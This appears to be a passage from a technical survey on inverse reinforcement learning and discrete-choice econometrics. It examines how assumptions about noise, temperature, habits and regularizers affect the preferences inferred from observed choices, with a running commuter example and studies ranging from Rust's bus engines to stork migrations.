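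By convex duality, W(v) is in turn the maximum over p of Σ p(a)v(a) − Ω(p). The maximizing p is the slope of W, which we already know gives the choice probabilities. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale λ and mean zero, then W(v) is λ log Σ exp(v(a)/λ) and Ω is λ times negative Shannon entropy.

The shocks also determine the reference policy. *Discrete choice prox-functions on the simplex* (2019) shows that the penalty is lowest at the probabilities the person's choices would have if every option had equal value before the shocks. If the shock to each road has a mean of λ log ρ(a) instead of zero, the Gumbel model gives exactly the Kullback–Leibler penalty with reference policy ρ. Assuming the wrong reference policy therefore means assuming the wrong average shocks.

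With two roads, the inferred difference in value depends on the distribution of the difference between the two shocks. If the commuter takes the bridge on 80% of mornings, the bridge's inferred advantage is the 80th percentile of that distribution. The table compares three such distributions, each with a standard deviation of 9.1 minutes, the value implied by Gumbel shocks with λ = 5 minutes.

| Share of mornings on the bridge | Logistic (Gumbel shocks) | Normal | Uniform |
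|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| 80% | 6.9 minutes | 7.6 minutes | 9.4 minutes |
| 99% | 23.0 minutes | 21.1 minutes | 15.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 34.5 minutes | 28.0 minutes | 15.7 minutes |

The normal and logistic columns are similar for common choices but differ more for rare ones. The uniform column corresponds to the Tsallis penalty with q = 2 when there are two roads. Its shocks are bounded, so a bad enough road is never chosen.

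Although every shock distribution gives a regularizer, some regularizers don't correspond to any shock distribution. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) notes that the link between choice probabilities and the slope of W does not depend on shocks, and *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium* (2026) uses this to build models of sequential route choice that no shocks could produce. Econometric results therefore cover many of the regularizers in IRL, including Shannon entropy, but not all.

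### Mistakes or reasons

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that a shock may be either the chooser's error in working out what an option is worth or a real influence on its worth that the analyst has left out. The two interpretations predict the same behavior but can imply opposite advice.

Suppose the commuter takes the bridge on 80 mornings in 100 because it is 6.9 minutes better on average and λ is 5 minutes. If the other 20 mornings are mistakes, an assistant that always sends the commuter over the bridge saves an average of 1.4 minutes a day. If the commuter has a reason on those mornings, such as an errand in the old town, the same assistant leaves them worse off by 5 log 1.25, or 1.1 minutes a day. The recorded choices and the inferred average reward are the same in both cases, but in the second, optimizing that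 reward ignores part of what the commuter wants.

### Rust's bus engines and the MCE model

Dynamic discrete choice extends the shock model to decisions with future consequences. Its standard example is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided when to replace each bus's engine. A worn engine costs more to maintain, but a replacement is expensive. Rust inferred these costs from the observed mileages and replacements.

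At each decision, the person sees a fresh shock for every action and chooses the best total, knowing that more shocks will come. The value of a state is then

V(s) = E[maxₐ (r(s,a) + ε(a) + γ E[V(s')])].

With independent Gumbel shocks, this is the smoothed maximum of the MCE model, and the choice probabilities are the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains the correspondence in full.

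The shocks also explain why the MCE commuter prefers roads that fork. At the second fork in the old town, the commuter will see a new shock for each branch and can take the better branch. The larger of the two shocks averages 5 log 2, or 3.5 minutes, which is the extra value calculated earlier. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, by contrast, responds to the current shock but plans as if there will be no others.

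Rust's model assumes that shocks are independent over time. A commuter's lasting dislike of tunnels violates this assumption, as do the repeated mistakes of the Overcooked players.

### Comparing groups with different amounts of noise

Changing the scale of the shocks is the same as changing the temperature, and marketing researchers encountered the effects when they compared groups of consumers. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere pointed out that the weights in a fitted logit model are preferences divided by the scale of the shocks, so two groups with the same preferences will have different weights if one group chooses more erratically.

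Suppose drivers in two cities all value a dollar as much as 3 minutes, but λ is 2 minutes in the first city and 6 in the second. A logit model gives weights of 0.5 per minute and 1.5 per dollar in the first city, and 0.17 per minute and 0.5 per dollar in the second. An analyst who compares these weights directly will conclude that drivers in the first city care three times as much about both time and money.

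If two groups differ only in noise, their estimated weights all differ by the same factor. Swait and Louviere's test fits one set of weights to both groups, with one extra parameter for the ratio of their scales. If this model fits about as well as separate models for each group, there is no evidence that the groups' relative preferences differ. If it fits much worse, the groups differ in more than noise. The test can't show whether a group has stronger preferences overall or smaller random shocks, because both produce the same choices.

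The same problem arises between individuals. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes an argument that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes is variety in scale. It compares models with and without scale differences on 10 data sets and favors including them.

This result carries over to sequential choice, as the derivations for a wrong temperature showed, but an analyst has to remove shaping before comparing rewards number by number. Economists usually remove it by fixing the reward of one action in each state, often at zero, as Rust did. If that action's true reward varies between states, fixing it adds shaping to the inferred reward, which can mislead someone who compares the groups' rewards or applies them to a new road network.

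### When ratios of preferences survive

Assuming the wrong shape for the shock distribution usually does more than change the scale of the inferred weights. However, *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation Despite Misspecifications* (Ruud, 1983) gives a condition under which the weights are all wrong by the same factor, so their ratios are right.

The condition concerns the explanatory variables, such as the differences in time and toll between two roads. The average of each variable over all trips on which the bridge has the same true advantage must be a linear function of that advantage. Variables that jointly follow a normal distribution satisfy this condition.

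A short argument shows why the condition is enough when there are two options. For any candidate weights, we can replace the predicted advantage for each trip with its average over trips with the same true advantage. This can't make the fit worse, because the commuter's choice depends on the variables only through the true advantage, and the logit log-likelihood is concave in the predicted advantage. Under Ruud's condition, the averaged prediction is a constant plus a multiple of the true advantage, so a rescaled copy of the true weights, with a suitable constant, fits at least as well as any other candidate.

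If the condition fails, the ratios can be wrong. Suppose a dollar is worth 2 minutes to the commuter, and the difference between the shocks is uniform between −10 and 10 minutes. On half of the trips, the tolls are equal and one road is 8 minutes faster, and the commuter takes it 90% of the time. On the other half, the times are equal and one road is a dollar cheaper, and the commuter takes it 60% of the time. An analyst who fits a logit model to these trips infers that a dollar is worth 8 × log 1.5 / log 9, or about 1.5 minutes. If the differences in time and toll had been jointly normal, the same analyst would have inferred the correct 2 minutes.

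Ruud conceded that the condition is too restrictive to apply in general. When it fails, the usual precaution of reporting "robust" standard errors doesn't help. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, warns that these errors have little justification in these models, because misspecification usually makes the estimates converge to the wrong values. The corrected errors then measure only how precisely those wrong values are estimated.

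Ruud's result also depends on the choice being static. In a sequential problem, the value of what comes next is an explanatory variable, and the analyst has to calculate it from the assumed shocks. If those are wrong, as when the Shannon observer overvalued the Tsallis commuter's later fork, this variable is wrong too, and even a favorable distribution of times and tolls will not correct it. The observer also rarely gets to choose that distribution, because the road network and the demonstrator's decisions determine which states appear in the log.

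### Learning from the order of choices alone

Charles Manski's maximum score estimator, from 1975, does not require the analyst to specify the shape of the shocks' distribution. For each candidate set of weights, the analyst counts how often the person chose the option that the weights rank higher, and keeps the weights with the highest count. With two options, the main assumption is that the difference between the shocks has a median of zero whatever the values of the explanatory variables, so the person takes the better option more than half the time. The amount of noise may vary from junction to junction.

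This estimator uses only the direction of each preference, but if the choices vary enough, it can also recover ratios, such as how many minutes a dollar is worth. Suppose the bridge is a dollar cheaper than the old town but slower, with a delay that depends on traffic. If the commuter usually takes the bridge when the delay is less than 2 minutes and usually avoids it when the delay is more than 2 minutes, a dollar is worth 2 minutes. If the delay is only ever 1 minute or 5 minutes, we can infer only that a dollar is worth between 1 and 5 minutes. The estimator therefore needs at least one variable that varies continuously over a wide enough range. It cannot recover the overall scale of the rewards, and it needs about eight times as much data to halve its error, whereas a correct logit model needs four times as much.

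Manski's assumption resembles Skalse and Abate's condition for recovering optimal policies with a Boltzmann-rational observer. Both require the best actions to be the most common, so in sequential problems both depend on what "best" means. Maximum score still works if the demonstrator usually takes the action with the highest Q*, because Q* doesn't involve the shocks. But the MCE commuter took the slower old town route on 62% of mornings because of its second fork. An observer who applied maximum score to travel times would conclude that the old town was faster. To correct this, the observer would need to know the value of the fork, which depends on the shock distribution that maximum score was meant to avoid specifying.

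### Shocks that can explain any behavior

Haile and colleagues' results on games show how much depends on Manski's median assumption. They study quantal response equilibrium, in which each player adds a random shock to the expected payoff of each action and chooses the action with the highest total, with correct expectations about how the others will play. Experimenters had often found that this model, usually with Gumbel shocks, fitted their subjects' behavior well. Haile and colleagues prove that if the analyst may choose the distribution of the shocks, the model can fit any behavior in any finite game, provided every action has positive probability. This remains true if the shocks must have mean zero and either be independent across actions or have the same distribution for every action.

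The proof also applies to a single person's choices. Suppose the bridge is 7 minutes worse than the old town on average, yet the commuter takes it on 80% of mornings. The old town has no shocks, while the bridge's shock could make it 10 minutes better than its average on 80% of mornings and 40 minutes worse on the rest, which averages zero. An ordinary bridge that sometimes closes could have shocks like these. The commuter then takes the bridge whenever it is 3 minutes better than the old town and avoids it whenever it is 47 minutes worse.

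The same problem can arise even when the shocks to both roads have the same distribution. Suppose both shocks are uniform between −20 and 20 minutes, but linked so that the bridge's shock is 8 minutes higher than the old town's on 80% of mornings and 32 minutes lower on the others. The commuter again chooses the worse road 80% of the time.

Under these assumptions, any behavior is compatible with any payoffs, so choices contain no information about unknown payoffs. Haile and colleagues stress that this is worse than being unable to determine the exact payoffs. An unrestricted reference policy had the same effect in the earlier derivation. The result also holds for any journey with a last step, because we can work backward from the destination and choose suitable shocks at each junction.

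Some restrictions do limit the behavior that the model can explain. If the shocks are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them between options leaves their joint distribution unchanged, options with higher average values are chosen more often. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) responded to an early draft of the theorem by restricting behavior directly. It requires, among other things, that better actions be more likely and that an action become more likely when its payoff rises. Independent Gumbel shocks satisfy these conditions, but models that group similar options, such as the nested logit, violate exchangeability by design.

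Observing the same person in several situations also helps if the shocks keep the same distribution. Suppose new lanes make the bridge 5 minutes faster and a tunnel 2 minutes faster, while the route through the old town takes as long as before. Haile and colleagues prove that, whatever the distribution is, neither the bridge's share of trips nor the combined share of the bridge and the tunnel can fall, so a fall in either means the model is wrong.

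Observed choices don't always pass such tests. Haile and colleagues cite experiments in which a fixed distribution of shocks predicted behavior poorly across games, and two groups of researchers suggest that the size of the shocks varies with the payoffs. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) derives inequalities between choices in different games from the fact that choice probabilities are slopes of a convex function. In a series of matching pennies games, the pooled data violated these inequalities, but the test could not reject the model for over half of the individual subjects. Pooling subjects can therefore make a model fail even if it describes many of them adequately.

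An MCE observer with an unrestricted reward can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so a close fit in one environment is poor evidence that the Shannon form is right.

### How far predictions move

*Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2023) calculates the lowest and highest values that a prediction can take across all shock distributions within a statistical distance δ of the assumed one. The preferences may differ from one distribution to another, as long as the model still reproduces the same choice probabilities. In the paper's applications, the mean and variance of each shock are fixed, which rules out a change of temperature alone.

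One study used Gumbel shocks to estimate how much more white American women gained in the marriage market from a college degree than from some college. It found that this premium was negative for women born in the early 1940s and positive for those born in the late 1960s. Christensen and Connault revisit this estimate in the 2021 version of their paper and find that at δ = 0.01 the bounds on the premium include both negative and positive values for every birth year. The shock distributions that produce these bounds look almost identical to the Gumbel distribution on a graph.

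Most of the uncertainty came from inferring the preferences rather than from predicting with them. When Christensen and Connault fixed the preferences at their original estimates and varied only the shocks, even the largest departures gave bounds about as wide as those at δ = 0.01. When they required the shock distribution to stay the same under certain reorderings of the potential spouses' education levels, the bounds shrank by about two thirds for δ up to 1, and the rise in the premium then held at δ = 0.01.

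The other application, Rust's model, bears directly on sequential inference. Christensen and Connault predict the gain in average welfare if maintenance costs fall by 10%. With Gumbel shocks, the gain is about 73, in units of the shocks' scale. It could range from 44.6 to 105.4 at δ = 0.01, and from near zero to 160.5 at δ = 1. The table gives the inferred costs at the two ends of each range.

| δ | Replacement and maintenance costs at the lowest gain | Ratio | Replacement and maintenance costs at the highest gain | Ratio |
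|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gumbel) | 10.2 and 2.29 | 4.4 | 10.2 and 2.29 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 7.3 and 1.40 | 5.2 | 13.4 and 3.31 | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 and 0.38 | 11.7 | 16.1 and 4.37 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 3.2 and 0.09 | 34 | 17.2 and 5.04 | 3.4 |

The ranking of replacement schedules depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so an error that scales both costs equally doesn't affect it. At δ = 0.01, the ratio changes much less than the costs themselves, so small departures act largely like a wrong temperature, even though the variance of the shocks is fixed. At δ = 1, the ratio differs tenfold between the two ends, so the ranking can change too. Other distributions at the same distance might give more extreme ratios, since the search was for extreme gains rather than extreme ratios.

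Replacements are rare, which probably explains part of this sensitivity. As in the comparison of logistic, normal and uniform shocks, inferences from rare choices depend on the tails of the distribution, where a small absolute change can be a large proportional one. Rust's data were also sparse, with no replacements at many mileages, so Christensen and Connault used the fitted Gumbel model's probabilities instead of the raw frequencies. Their bounds therefore show how much the results could vary under other distributions if the Gumbel model's predictions were exactly right. The choice of statistical distance matters less, as two other measures in their published supplement gave bounds for Rust's model that were at most 30% narrower.

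More data of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity. As *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) explains, Norets and Tang proved that when the states are discrete and the shock distribution is unknown, the choices determine only a range of possible preferences. For choices between two actions, *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete-Choice Models* (2016) narrows the problem by assuming that the reward depends on a weighted sum of observed variables, and it estimates the weights without specifying the shock distribution. Its method relies on how choice probabilities respond to small changes in those variables, so the variables must vary continuously. This could in principle work for engine mileage, but not for a gridworld with four tile colors.

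## Methods for detecting and estimating the behavior model

An observer can't tell from a log of one environment, however long, that they have assumed the wrong regularizer. Cao and colleagues prove that the entropy model can fit any policy that gives every action a positive probability, whatever function v of the state replaces V in the reward formula. They take an agent with the resulting reward and define the gap as the agent's value function minus v, divided by λ. By the Bellman equation, the exponential of the gap in each state is a weighted average, over actions, of the exponential of γ times the expected gap in the next state. Since γ is less than 1, the smallest gap can't be negative and the largest can't be positive, so the gap is zero everywhere and the agent behaves exactly as observed.

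If v is zero, the reward is λ log π. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* starts from this solution and notes that when people don't follow the entropy model, the method still returns a well-defined reward, though not necessarily their own.

The same is true of other smooth regularizers. Jeon and colleagues' recovery formula gives a reward that makes the observed policy optimal under whichever penalty the observer assumes. An observer who assumes Shannon entropy and one who assumes Tsallis entropy can therefore both fit the log perfectly, and recording more mornings won't show which is right. If the observer restricts the reward to a few features, a model can fit badly, but the observer then can't tell whether the regularizer or the list of features is wrong.

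### Changing the menu

Closing a road can distinguish between behavior models that otherwise fit equally well. The Tsallis commuter from earlier (q = 2, λ = 1) has three roads worth 0.6, 0.3 and 0 minutes. When only the two lower-valued roads are open, the commuter takes them with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35, and a Shannon observer who assumes the same λ infers a gap of log(0.65/0.35), or 0.619 minutes. With all three open, the same observer infers a gap of 2.303 minutes between the same two roads. If the values of the roads haven't changed, the two estimates can't both be right, so the Shannon model is wrong.

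Assuming a different temperature for each menu doesn't make the model fit. To make the two gaps agree, the temperature would have to be 3.7 times as high when only two roads are open. But then the best road would be 2.30 minutes better than the middle one when only those two are open, and only 0.64 minutes better when all three are.

The observer can also use the contradiction to estimate the regularizer. For each candidate Tsallis exponent q, the observer calculates the reward gap between the lower two roads separately from each menu, then divides one estimate by the other. The temperature cancels, and the correct exponent gives a ratio of 1.

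| Assumed penalty | Gap with three roads open, divided by gap with two open |
|---|---|
| Shannon (q near 1) | 3.7 |
| Tsallis, q = 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Tsallis, q = 2 (correct) | 1.0 |
| Tsallis, q = 3 | 0.4 |

The amount of data needed depends on which road closes. In 100 mornings with all three roads open, the commuter takes the worst road about 3 times, while the Shannon model fitted to the pair predicts about 13. If the worst road closes instead, the best road's share of trips on the other two roads falls only from 65.5% to 65.0%, a change that would take tens of thousands of mornings to detect.

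A contradiction doesn't prove that the penalty is Tsallis, because people who group similar options, or who spend effort learning about them, also break the Shannon rule. Real closures are harder to interpret because when the best road closes, its traffic moves to the others and changes their value.

### Separating a habit from a preference

The menu test does not detect a fixed habit. If the commuter has a default ρ, and closing one road leaves the relative defaults of the others unchanged, the odds between any two open roads stay the same. An observer who assumes no habit therefore makes the same mistake on every menu and never sees a contradiction.

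Two commuters who share both the reward and the habit but have different temperatures can expose it. For a single choice between roads a and b, commuter i's log odds are

Lᵢ = log(ρ(a)/ρ(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/λᵢ.

Subtracting one commuter's log odds from the other's removes the habit:

L₁ − L₂ = (r(a) − r(b)) (1/λ₁ − 1/λ₂).

The last factor is the same for every pair of roads, so the observer learns all the differences in reward up to a common scale factor. Suppose the bridge saves 1 minute and a tunnel saves 3 minutes compared with the old town, but both commuters have a habit of driving through the old town.

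| Road | True saving | Default | Share when λ = 1 minute | Share when λ = 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old town | 0 | 70% | 21.5% | 47.4% |
| Bridge | 1 minute | 20% | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| Tunnel | 3 minutes | 10% | 61.8% | 30.3% |

The log odds of choosing the bridge over the old town are 0.5 higher for the more careful commuter than for the noisier one, and the log odds of choosing the tunnel over the old town are 1.5 higher. Both routes are therefore faster than the old town, and the tunnel saves three times as much time as the bridge. An observer who assumes no habit would wrongly conclude from either commuter's choices that the bridge is slower than the old town.

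The observer must know which commuter is more careful. If the roles were reversed, the same shares would imply that both roads lose time and that the habit strongly favors them. To recover the habit as well, the observer needs the ratio of the two temperatures. Data from more commuters doesn't determine this ratio, because adding a constant to every 1/λᵢ and subtracting that constant times the reward from the log of the habit leaves every prediction unchanged. A third commuter does provide a check, since that person's log odds must differ from the others' in the same 1-to-3 proportion.

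Assuming that both commuters share a default habit is a strong assumption. Under policy compression, the default is a person's own average behavior, which changes with temperature, so a rushed commuter and a relaxed one would have different defaults. The subtraction also works only for single choices. On a longer journey, the noisier commuter places a higher value on later forks, so the two no longer value the roads the same way.

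### Several environments

Watching people pursue one reward in two environments gives the observer another test. Writing the reward once for each environment and subtracting gives, for every state and action,

λ log(π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s)) = V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s')] − V₁(s) + γ₁E₁[V₁(s')].

With n states and k actions, these are nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. If the two environments differ enough, they determine the reward up to an added constant, but Cao and colleagues also allow for the case where the equations have no solution. No reward then fits both policies, so at least one of the observer's assumptions is false.

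Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "differ enough" into a condition that an observer can check. The matrix of coefficients must have rank 2n − 1, one less than the number of unknowns, because a constant always remains free. This condition is both necessary and sufficient, and it held for all 100 of their randomly generated pairs of environments, each with 18 states and 5 actions.

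Those environments give 90 equations with a rank of 35, which leaves 55 independent conditions that a wrong model could violate. On a map with ten junctions and two turns at each, only one such condition remains. The test therefore has much more power when people have many actions to choose from.

A wrong temperature passes this test if it is the same in both environments, and so does a fixed habit. If the habit is represented by a default policy ρ, each policy π in the equation becomes π/ρ, and ρ cancels from the ratio. The observer then recovers r + λ log ρ, up to a constant, and the test does not reveal the error. This reward correctly predicts what the commuter will do on a third road network if the habit persists there, but it is a bad basis for recommending which road to take.

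A wrong regularizer is easier to detect. Rolland and colleagues extend their results from entropy to any strongly convex regularizer, so an observer could set up the equations for several candidate regularizers and discard those for which no reward satisfies the equations. They leave open whether a better choice of regularizer would describe real behavior more accurately. If a regularizer lets people never take some actions, those actions supply only inequalities, which weakens the test.

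Changing only the discount factor can also be enough to identify the reward. In a noisy gridworld with 100 states, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant from behavior under two levels of movement noise, and separately from behavior under two discount factors. The observer would have to know both discount factors, which is hard with people.

No number of environments is enough to identify the full reward if part of the state evolves by itself, as the weather does. A commuter's choice of road doesn't affect the sun, so a log of those choices contains no evidence of whether the commuter loves sunshine. This gap doesn't matter for choosing roads. In a gridworld with wind, Rolland and colleagues never identified the full reward, but the reward they recovered from four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, gave optimal behavior under other winds. In a model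 of a firm's investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, short of the 799 required to identify the reward. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features made it fully identifiable.

These results require exact policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that an observer with a finite log can infer a badly wrong reward even when the rank condition holds. In their two-state example, the expert earns 1 in the good state and 0 in the other. Actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment, and one action has a tiny effect in the second. The expert therefore acts almost at random in both, and a completely reversed reward fits its behavior almost as well as the true one. In a third environment, where actions matter, optimizing the reversed reward loses about 4.8 in true reward, equivalent to nearly five steps in the good state.

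One proposal is to replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which measure how different the two environments are. When the angles are large, a reward that makes both experts look nearly optimal is guaranteed to work well elsewhere. When they are small, a slight error in the estimated policies can become a large error in the reward. Passing a consistency test is therefore reassuring only if the demonstrators had real reasons to behave differently in the two environments.

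### Estimating the temperature by fixing the size of the reward

Behavior alone does not determine the scale of the reward, so estimating temperature requires another constraint. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) fix the size of the reward. They study two-player zero-sum games in which both players respond noisily with the same unknown temperature. The payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ.

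Taking logarithms of the players' choice probabilities gives linear equations for θ/λ. The method solves them by least squares and then assumes that θ has length 1, which determines λ. Virk and colleagues prove that this works exactly when the equations determine the direction of θ and the players don't choose uniformly at random. If they do, θ/λ is zero and the temperature λ can't be determined. The errors in θ and λ shrink with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many games halve them.

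The temperature estimate depends on the assumed length of θ. In one simulation, the true length was 5 and the true temperature was 2. An observer who assumed a length of 1 would estimate a temperature of 0.4. Virk and colleagues tried assumed lengths from a tenth to ten times the true length, and the error in the direction of θ stayed low throughout. The method therefore recovers the relative importance of the features without knowledge of the temperature, but its temperature estimate measures noise relative to an assumed strength of preference.

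The same game can also be used to check the entropy model. Each player had 20 actions, which gives 38 equations for 8 unknown ratios. If the model and features are correct, all 38 equations agree apart from sampling error. Least squares gives an estimate even when they disagree, so the observer has to check how well it fits.

### Demonstrators with different levels of skill

IRLEED, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, gives each demonstrator a precision βᵢ and a personal error εᵢ in the reward. It fits both, along with the shared weights θ*, by maximum likelihood. It adjusts θ* to match all the demonstrators' behavior, with more weight on those with higher βᵢ. If the model of a demonstrator earns more than the demonstrator did under that person's inferred reward, the method lowers βᵢ.

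The likelihood can't separate βᵢ, θ* and εᵢ, because demonstrator i's behavior depends only on the product βᵢ(θ* + εᵢ). With five demonstrators and ten features, the data determine at most 50 numbers, while the model has 65 unknowns. Setting the shared reward θ* to zero and attributing all behavior to the personal errors εᵢ fits as well as the true parameters do. The practical version of the method therefore penalizes large personal errors, which amounts to assuming that people mostly want the same thing. The paper proves that the true θ* is among the values that maximize the likelihood, but doesn't guarantee that the method recovers it.

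In a gridworld, the researchers simulated five demonstrators at each of 121 combinations of precision and accuracy, with 100 random seeds for each. IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average than those from ordinary maximum entropy IRL. The advantage was greatest when the demonstrators were precise but had inaccurate rewards. Both methods could do well with imprecise demonstrators, so modeling the reward errors seems to have mattered more than modeling the noise. The demonstrators followed IRLEED's model, so this experiment doesn't test the case where that model is wrong.

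Other tests used less artificial data. For two Atari games, the researchers combined a trained agent's play with recordings of human play, in which the screenshots differed from the simulator's in color and timing. IRLEED scored 17% higher on average than the same learning algorithm without the demonstrator model. Outside the gridworld, the researchers measured only how well the learned policies performed. A policy can improve because the method ignores poor demonstrators, even if the inferred reward is wrong.

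### Temperatures of migrating storks

IRLEED requires each demonstration to be labeled with who produced it. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) instead infers groups from unlabeled trajectories. Its model has K rewards and H temperatures, and each trajectory comes from one reward and one temperature. For example, two birds can have the same destination (reward) but differ in how directly they fly there (temperature).

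To make the groups identifiable, Zhu and colleagues require each reward to average zero over the actions in every state, which removes shaping, and to have length 1, which removes the scale. They assume that the transition probabilities and discount factor are known and that every state can be reached from every other. They prove that the distribution of trajectories determines the rewards, the temperatures and the share of each group if the trajectories have at least 2KHS − 1 steps, where S is the number of states. Under the same conditions, a model with KH rewards and only one temperature can't reproduce the distribution.

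In simulations on an 8-by-10 grid, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters, chose the correct numbers of rewards and temperatures in 90% to 100% of runs, each with 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps. When the correct model had two rewards and two temperatures, it predicted each action only slightly better than a model with four rewards and one temperature. Over 1,000 actions, this difference made a typical new trajectory about nine times as probable under the correct model. When trajectories had ten steps, adding more of them improved the estimated rewards but hardly helped to classify individual trajectories.

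Zhu and colleagues then analyzed 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks. They divided the map into 7,893 cells, each 20 kilometers wide, and recorded each day's movement as one of eight directions or staying put. The model with the best BIC had four rewards and three temperatures (0.54, 0.80 and 1.05). The best model with a single temperature scored 179 points worse, which is strong evidence against it among the models compared. The evidence for four rewards rather than three is weak, with a difference of 1.75 points. These scores assume that all 140 migrations are independent, although many come from the same birds.

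The identification theorem gives little support for this application. With 12 groups and 7,893 states, it requires trajectories of 189,431 steps, while the storks' averaged about 74. Shorter trajectories may well be enough, because the requirement is sufficient rather than necessary and the stork model has only five reward features, but the theorem doesn't show this.

The meaning of the temperatures is also uncertain. Because every reward has length 1, a bird that cares more about its destination looks the same as a bird that makes fewer mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that birds with higher temperatures tended to fly farther ahead of the others. They connect this with earlier research in which storks at the front of a flock circled irregularly while searching for rising air, which the birds behind then used. If that explanation is right, some of the behavior modeled as noise is useful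 exploration.

All the models in the comparison use plain entropy, so none allows for habitual routes. A shared habit would add λ log ρ to the inferred reward, and this term differs between temperatures. The model requires birds in one reward group to have the same reward at every temperature, so a shared habit might produce extra reward groups.

### Bounds on suboptimality instead of temperatures

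*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the regularizer. The observer specifies only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The method keeps every reward function that satisfies all the limits. Each limit is a linear constraint, so standard linear programming can search the resulting set.

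For the earlier commuter whose habit favored the old town, the bridge saves 1 minute. At a temperature of 1 minute, this commuter takes it on only 23% of mornings and so loses an average of 0.77 minutes a day. If the observer assumes a limit of 1 minute a day on this loss, the bridge can be better by at most 1/0.77, or 1.3 minutes, and the old town by at most 1/0.23, or 4.3 minutes. This range is wide but includes the true value, which a Shannon observer with no habit in the model would miss.

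A second commuter with the same habit and a temperature of 0.25 minutes takes the bridge on 86% of mornings. With a limit of 0.2 minutes a day, this commuter's choices are consistent with the bridge being better by at most 1.4 minutes or the old town by at most 0.23. Rewards that satisfy both commuters' limits range from a 0.23-minute advantage for the old town to a 1.3-minute advantage for the bridge. The observer has narrowed the range without assuming anything about habits or noise.

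A limit that is too tight can rule out the true reward. If the observer had declared a limit of 0.5 minutes for the first commuter, the bridge could be better by at most 0.65 minutes, which is less than its true advantage. Some rewards would still satisfy both limits, so the observer would have no sign of the mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance.

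If the limits are valid, adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set and never removes the true reward. Kim and colleagues prove that if some mixture of demonstrators comes close to the truly optimal policy and the demonstrators' limits are tight, that policy is nearly optimal under every reward left in the set. They prove a similar result without any near-optimal demonstrator, as long as the demonstrators' constraints together rule out every badly wrong reward.

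They also prove a negative result about a maximum entropy estimator that sets each demonstrator's temperature in advance from the declared limit. For some datasets, the first of those guarantees makes the feasible-set error arbitrarily small, while the estimator's error stays above a fixed positive constant. The estimator maximizes one likelihood over all the demonstrations, which tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, while the feasible set has to satisfy each demonstrator's limit separately. The result doesn't cover estimators that learn the temperatures from the data.

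In an experiment, simulated people crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts and differed in which shortcuts they knew. The table shows how much reward the truly optimal policy loses on average under the inferred reward, so zero is best.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
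| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different shortcut | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the first row, the twentieth demonstrator knows every shortcut and acts optimally. In the second row, no demonstrator knows more than one shortcut, but together they cover all 20. Their mistakes come from ignorance rather than random noise, and a temperature describes such mistakes badly. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to maximum entropy, because Kim and colleagues fixed β at 1 for every demonstrator instead of estimating it.

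They found a similar contrast with a small language model that learned a reward from five simulated demonstrators, each able to use only one of five arithmetic tools. The feasible-set reward ranked the optimal answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy reward. A constant reward would score 50%.

The feasible set always contains a constant reward, under which all behavior is equally good. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues pick the reward that most favors the demonstrators over a baseline, such as random behavior. This brings back an assumption about the demonstrators' goals, though a weaker one than a complete behavior model.

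### Can any method do without such assumptions?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that no method can identify the behavior model from behavior alone. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into policies. For any reward function and any observed policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward. An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore learns nothing about the reward, even from perfect knowledge of the policy. Whatever the observer then does, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible choice.

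Unrestricted reference policies and unrestricted shocks led to the same conclusion earlier. The usual remedy would be to prefer simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations of any policy are close to the shortest possible:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces the observed policy.
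- The person wants to take exactly the observed actions, and the planner greedily maximizes this reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly the observed actions, and the planner greedily minimizes this reward.

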